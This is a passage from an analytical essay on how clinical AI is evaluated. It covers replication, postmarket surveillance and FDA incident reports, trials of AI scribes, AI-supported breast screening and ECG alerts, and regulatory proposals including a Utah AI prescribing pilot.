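Coiera and colleagues describe a trade-off behind this confusion. A close copy of a study tests whether the original result was valid, while a looser copy tests whether it applies more widely. Introducing the same order-entry system in the same way at a similar hospital might overturn the first finding. Changing only the rollout would test whether the rollout affects the result. Studying deaths after hospitals introduce any electronic record would test a much broader idea, but a different result could not refute the original.

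Coiera and colleagues accept that local context strongly affects results, but they reject the view of some implementation researchers that results should therefore vary every time. They argue that this view would leave the field with no general principles and no way to tell a bad study from an unusual hospital. They suggest adjusting statistically for differences between settings, as researchers already do for differences between patients, but they admit that good quantitative methods for this do not yet exist.

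Coiera and Tong (2021), in *Replication studies in the clinical decision support literature*, found 12 replications among 4,063 publications on clinical decision support in 28 journals, or 0.3%. Six of the 12 re-examined Han's finding, and none of those six reproduced the rise in deaths. Of the other six, two tested variants of a technology and four checked measurement instruments.

Coiera and Liu restate the result in *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022), saying that half of the replications could not reproduce the original findings. Those failures all concern one disputed study, so the figure is not a general failure rate. The finding that replication is rare is more solid. Coiera and Liu also mention a widely cited model for predicting COVID-19 deaths, whose performance three later studies could not robustly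 reproduce.

Researchers can't repeat every study, so Coiera and colleagues would give priority to results that are important, surprising, or based on small samples or doubtful methods. Babylon's announcement would have met nearly all of these criteria.

### The shift towards surveillance

Replication assumes that a product stays the same between tests. Generative AI, which includes chatbots built on large language models, fits this assumption poorly. In *AI as an ecosystem* (2024), Coiera and David Fraile-Navarro argue that traditional methods may not be enough for generative AI, because the same input can produce different outputs and its inner structure is hard to inspect. They suggest treating it as an ecosystem and estimating how well the whole ecosystem keeps working as conditions or tasks change. This means relying less on assessing products before they reach the market and more on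 monitoring them afterwards.

The 2019 position paper already predicted that evaluation would become continuous, so this is a change of emphasis. The *Lancet* letter, however, proposed surveillance after randomised trials. If surveillance replaces those trials, patients will be exposed to the product before anyone knows whether it helps. Monitoring a system in use can reveal failures, but it is hard to show a benefit without a comparison group.

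Surveillance also depends on people noticing and reporting problems. The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. In 2023 Coiera, Magrabi and two Macquarie colleagues published an analysis of 266 reports filed between January 2015 and October 2021 about 25 devices that used machine learning. Of the reports, 175 described hazards that could have caused harm and 43 described actual harm, including two deaths.

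The researchers traced 218 of the 266 reports, or 82%, to problems getting data into the device, such as scanners that broke down or produced spoiled images. They traced 25, or 9%, to algorithm errors. But a single mammography machine generated 184 of the reports, including nearly all the mechanical failures. Without that machine, algorithm errors would make up 25 of 82 reports, or about 30%. The finding that safety involves more than algorithms still holds, but the 82% figure mostly reflects one product.

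Few reports described problems with how people used the devices, but these more often involved harm: 10 of 18 (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 reports of device problems (13%). Part of this gap may arise because people who misuse a device without consequences have little reason to tell the FDA.

Five of the 18 concerned a home heart monitor that showed a normal rhythm while users were having a heart attack. The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and its manufacturer pointed out that the rhythm can stay normal during a heart attack. The readings may therefore have been accurate, but at least one user took them as reassurance and delayed going to hospital. The manufacturer blamed user error, whereas Coiera and his colleagues think designers should anticipate this kind of mistake.

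Incident reports cannot show how often any of this happens, because they do not count the times a device worked. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, and the researchers could not check them independently. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Cohen and co-authors examined FDA reports on about 950 devices and similarly judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing safety and effectiveness. A device may have many reports simply because many of its users are careless. One blood glucose monitor had 275 reports, many of which attributed the problem to the user, in one case for using expired test strips.

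A low number of reports doesn't show that a device is safe, either. Lin and colleagues found reports of 489 adverse events, all involving just 36 of their 691 devices. Some of the other 655 may be very safe, but Price, in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, argues that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. Worse performance in one group of patients, or a poor fit with a hospital's workflow, may never produce an incident that anyone would report. The 2023 analysis cites a sepsis predictor whose AUC was 0.63 in real use, although its manufacturer had claimed 0.73 to 0.83. A hospital would find a shortfall like that only by comparing predictions with what happened to patients.

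Recalls are a cruder signal, but they suggest monitoring should start immediately. MedTech Dive reported that in a 2025 study of 950 AI devices, about 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation.

To address these gaps, the IMIA group proposes learning health systems, in which hospitals use evidence from their own care to keep changing how they work. In 2019 the group suggested that institutions could monitor algorithm performance, national bodies could oversee safety, and international bodies could address ethics. Cresswell and colleagues were still calling for stronger evaluation in 2023, and Scott and colleagues returned to learning health systems in 2025.

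## Where others disagree, and what recent trials show

Most people who work on clinical AI agree that patient outcomes matter, but they disagree about how much a hospital should know about a product's effect on outcomes before adopting it, and who should have to find out.

### AI scribes and the value of saved time

AI scribes offer a good case for adopting a tool without outcome data. They write notes, and most doctors would happily write fewer of them. Paul Lukac, who led a trial of scribes in Los Angeles, says in UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* that doctors often spend two hours on paperwork for every hour of patient care. Jacqueline You, who studied burnout among scribe users, finds the burnout data as powerful as the stories of doctors going home to play with their children, according to HealthDay's *Ambient Documentation Technology Helps to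 Reduce Clinician Burnout*. She also wants more research. Exhaustion is bad for doctors whether or not it harms patients, and Coiera's own theory allows a tool to be valuable at an early step of the chain.

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors to one of two commercial scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, Nabla cut the time spent writing each note by 9.5% relative to the control group. DAX made no significant difference. Doctors with Nabla saved 41 seconds per note, but the control group also got 18 seconds faster, so the net gain was 23 seconds. The gain was small partly because doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole gain came from those visits, it would be about 78 seconds in each. Burnout scores improved by about 7% with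 either scribe, a secondary result that Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm.

In a second randomised trial, 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin received a scribe in week 1, 7 or 13, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports a 20% fall in burnout, 21 fewer minutes in notes and 30 fewer minutes of work outside working hours. But *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the last figure fell to about 11 minutes, and lost statistical significance, when the most extreme 3% of observations were left out. The saving in note time held up in a similar check. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (Haimovich and Fazel, 2026) notes that professional fulfilment, the trial's other main outcome,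 did not meet its significance criterion. The doctors in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, and they rated their own exhaustion.

Haimovich and Fazel also describe a much larger observational study by Rotenstein and colleagues, which followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, 1,809 of whom adopted AI scribes. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours and saw about half a patient more per week. The time they spent in the record outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that such modest time savings are unlikely to fully explain the drop in burnout that earlier studies found.

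AI scribes may make clinicians feel better by making the consultation itself less tiring. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), trained observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore. Documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, and the share of time clinicians spent in eye contact with patients rose from about 70% to 77%. Total time per patient barely changed. Clinicians may also feel better because they expect to. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most doctors reported saving hours a week outside clinic, but according to software logs, the heaviest users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on writing notes. Burnout did not change significantly in that pilot.

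The process benefits are probably real, but they are small and vary by product. In the meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, the pooled estimate for documentation time is compatible with anything from a large saving to a moderate increase.

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, accept that scribes save time, but ask whether scribes are safe and how patients fare compared with other ways of taking notes. Doctors decide what matters and test explanations as they write notes, so handing the note to software may change how they think. In Y-KNOT, a project the paper cites, expert raters judged that about one in six AI-drafted assessments before anaesthesia had a negative effect on clinical decisions. In a patient survey it cites, a meaningful proportion said they might withhold sensitive information from an always-listening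 device. Errors in notes can also spread to other software that uses them, including other AI. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro concede that manual note-taking has risks too, because tired doctors make mistakes that scribes may help prevent.

Other reviewers have found much the same gap. Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Digital Scribes*, examined 16 studies published up to February 2025 and found none that included the patient's perspective. Fraile-Navarro himself led one of the 16. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, looked at six evaluations of scribes in routine use, and none had measured communication between doctors and patients with a validated questionnaire. Ekstrom chose the six as illustrations, so they don't cover every evaluation. The Los Angeles team has since begun to fill this gap by comparing patients' ratings of their doctors' communication with and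 without a scribe (ISRCTN, *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, 2026). These ratings would be a useful measure of experience, but they would not detect a missed diagnosis.

The safety data from the trials are thin. Lukac and colleagues received one report of a mild adverse event, and doctors said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". Most of these were omissions or wrong pronouns. The doctors used a scribe in roughly 15,000 visits, so a serious harm that happens once in 10,000 visits would have turned up only once or twice, and only if someone had noticed it, which is particularly hard with omissions. The Wisconsin team gave 7,966 notes average scores of 4.99 for comprehensibility, 4.44 for accuracy and 3.97 for pulling information together, apparently out of 5. Notes that read well despite errors or gaps could encourage the automation bias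 described earlier.

Coiera sets a lower standard for tools that replace an adequate service, but even that requires evidence that patients do no worse, and these trials were too small and too short to provide it. Hospitals could start with an audit, which is cheaper than a trial. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors checked 356 AI-written notes for omissions, inventions, unwanted additions and bias, and rated how much harm each error could cause if nobody corrected it. An audit like this would be more informative if the checkers also rated notes that doctors had written unaided.

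### Whether accuracy reaches the patient

According to ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026), Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg, who work on machine learning for healthcare, argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 that hospitals are adopting AI without knowing whether it improves outcomes. Coiera has made the same argument for years. The best response to it is the MASAI trial, which Kristina Lång and her colleagues ran in breast screening in Sweden.

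MASAI randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. In their follow-up in *The Lancet*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due. These tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening.

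| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial set out to show that AI-supported screening was no worse on interval cancers, and it did. The 12% reduction in these cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. Sweden already had a good screening service, so doing no worse with less work is a success by Coiera's standard for replacement services.

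The benefit of the extra detection is less clear. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening round, so those women got an earlier diagnosis. Others may never have caused harm, which is Coiera's worry about thyroid scans. Later screening rounds should help show how many cancers were of each kind, but measuring the effect on deaths would take longer.

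At least one trial has measured deaths. Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested software in Taiwan that read hospital patients' heart tracings and alerted doctors to those at high risk of dying. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% of the alert group died within 90 days, against 4.3% of the control group. The difference barely reached statistical significance, and researchers should repeat the trial elsewhere, but it is direct evidence that an accurate warning can save lives. The alerts went to doctors who were already treating the patient and could act at once.

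Accurate AI may not help the public make better medical decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain ten written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or any source they liked, such as a search engine. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and sometimes missed the right answer when the model gave it.

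Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Developers would have to test that with people, though, because the problem didn't show up in the scores when the models were tested alone. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and somebody in real pain might describe them more fully.

A study in Nairobi falls somewhere between these results. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a tool that checks decisions during the consultation and warns of possible mistakes. The clinic chain Penda Health worked with OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, on the study. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in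 the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The better decisions may still have helped some patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the doctor does, so even a large study can miss a benefit to the few whose recovery depends on their care. Expert review of errors may be the most sensitive measure available for a tool like AI Consult, if the reviewers are right about which errors matter.

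Accurate AI most clearly benefited patients in Sweden and Taiwan, where trained staff received its output as part of a task they already did. Four studies are too few to establish a rule, but ranking the systems by accuracy would not have predicted the results.

### Whether trials can keep up

MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and reported its interval cancer results in 2026. A software company might replace its product several times in that period. Critics of outcome trials draw different conclusions from this.

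The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, argues in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* for concentrating on monitoring after launch. It accepts that premarket checks are necessary but warns that heavier ones could delay lifesaving devices and raise costs. It would add surveillance only for devices that can give different outputs for the same input and could cause meaningful harm. Manufacturers would rerun the original tests on devices that adapt to new data, less and less often if the results stay stable. For devices with built-in randomness, hospitals would pool data on errors, safety events and bad outcomes in a registry.

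This would cost little and catch some failures that premarket review misses. But a device can be perfectly consistent without helping patients, and Paragon's filter would leave such a device to the ordinary safety processes. Rerunning the original tests can detect changes in the software but not in the patient population. A registry of hospitals that all use the device has no comparison group unless someone adds one.

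The Tony Blair Institute argues in *The Risk of Standing Still* that when a technology could improve care for billions of people, delay may be the greater harm. If the Taiwanese trial's result is right, a hospital with 10,000 similar patients a year would have about 70 more deaths if it waited a year to install the alerts. But nobody could have calculated this before the trial, and waiting to install a useless product would cause no extra deaths. The institute also asks for safeguards and for comparison with current practice, so its position is closer to Coiera's than the title suggests.

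A more technical objection is that a trial may test a version of a product that is no longer in use. Afshar and Baumann could not control updates to their scribe and received no notice of them, so the software in week 15 might have differed from the software in week 2. They checked usage and documentation data every two weeks for sudden shifts and investigated any they found. This kept the randomised comparison and added the kind of monitoring that Coiera and Fraile-Navarro proposed for generative AI in 2024.

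In *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the 2025 report of a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA*, Angus, Khera and colleagues concede much of the critics' case. They say a tool's effect depends on its interface, its users' training and the setting, so a full evaluation of one tool might need several trials. They call relying on conventional randomised trials by default "quite impractical". Measuring outcomes can cost more than building the tool, and a study of whether a smartwatch could detect an irregular heartbeat had to enrol more than 400,000 people.

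Angus and colleagues propose making trials faster. Hospitals could run them inside the electronic health record, or use platform trials, which test several products under one continuing protocol. Insurers and other industries already compare versions of their software by random assignment, but health systems rarely do. They also want a national data network and public money for better methods, because most current standards check safety or compliance, not whether a tool improves health. Wiens is one of the report's many co-authors, so the report and her article with Goldenberg are not independent opinions.

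The Los Angeles trial suggests this is feasible for some questions. It enrolled 238 doctors, ran for two months and used data that the hospital already collected, though publication took almost eleven months more. Effects on survival or cancer would take much longer to measure, even with an efficient design.

Wiens and Goldenberg do not want to slow innovation either. ICT&health cites a 2025 study led by Paige Nong, which found that about 65% of US hospitals used AI-assisted predictive tools and that only two-thirds of those hospitals had assessed the tools' accuracy. Roughly one US hospital in five therefore used predictive tools without having checked their accuracy. Faster outcome trials would not help those hospitals much, because they had not done even the easier test of accuracy.

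Coiera himself favours speed. He is the lead author of the Australian roadmap, so it is not a rebuttal of his views. In it, he and his colleagues want regulators to abandon the "certify once" model and keep checking AI as it changes. They expect safety assessment to rely more on monitoring after launch for scribes than for other AI. They also propose national demonstration sites with fully funded evaluations of process, cost and clinical outcomes, and want hospitals to include clinical outcomes in routine monitoring. None of their 28 recommendations makes a randomised trial a condition of adoption. Their approach is compatible with Coiera's earlier work, but it relies heavily on surveillance that Australia has yet to fund properly.

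Utah is testing an AI that prescribes, with physician review that decreases in stages. A state-approved pilot that began in October 2026 lets software from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review (2026). The software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

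These reviews assess the software's decisions, not patient outcomes, and oversight loosens as the number of patients grows, whether or not their acne improves. The first stage is also short. If the software made a serious mistake in 1% of cases, there would be about a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients. Acne creams are a fairly safe place to start, and the outcome would be unusually easy to measure because patients could send photographs before treatment and three months later.
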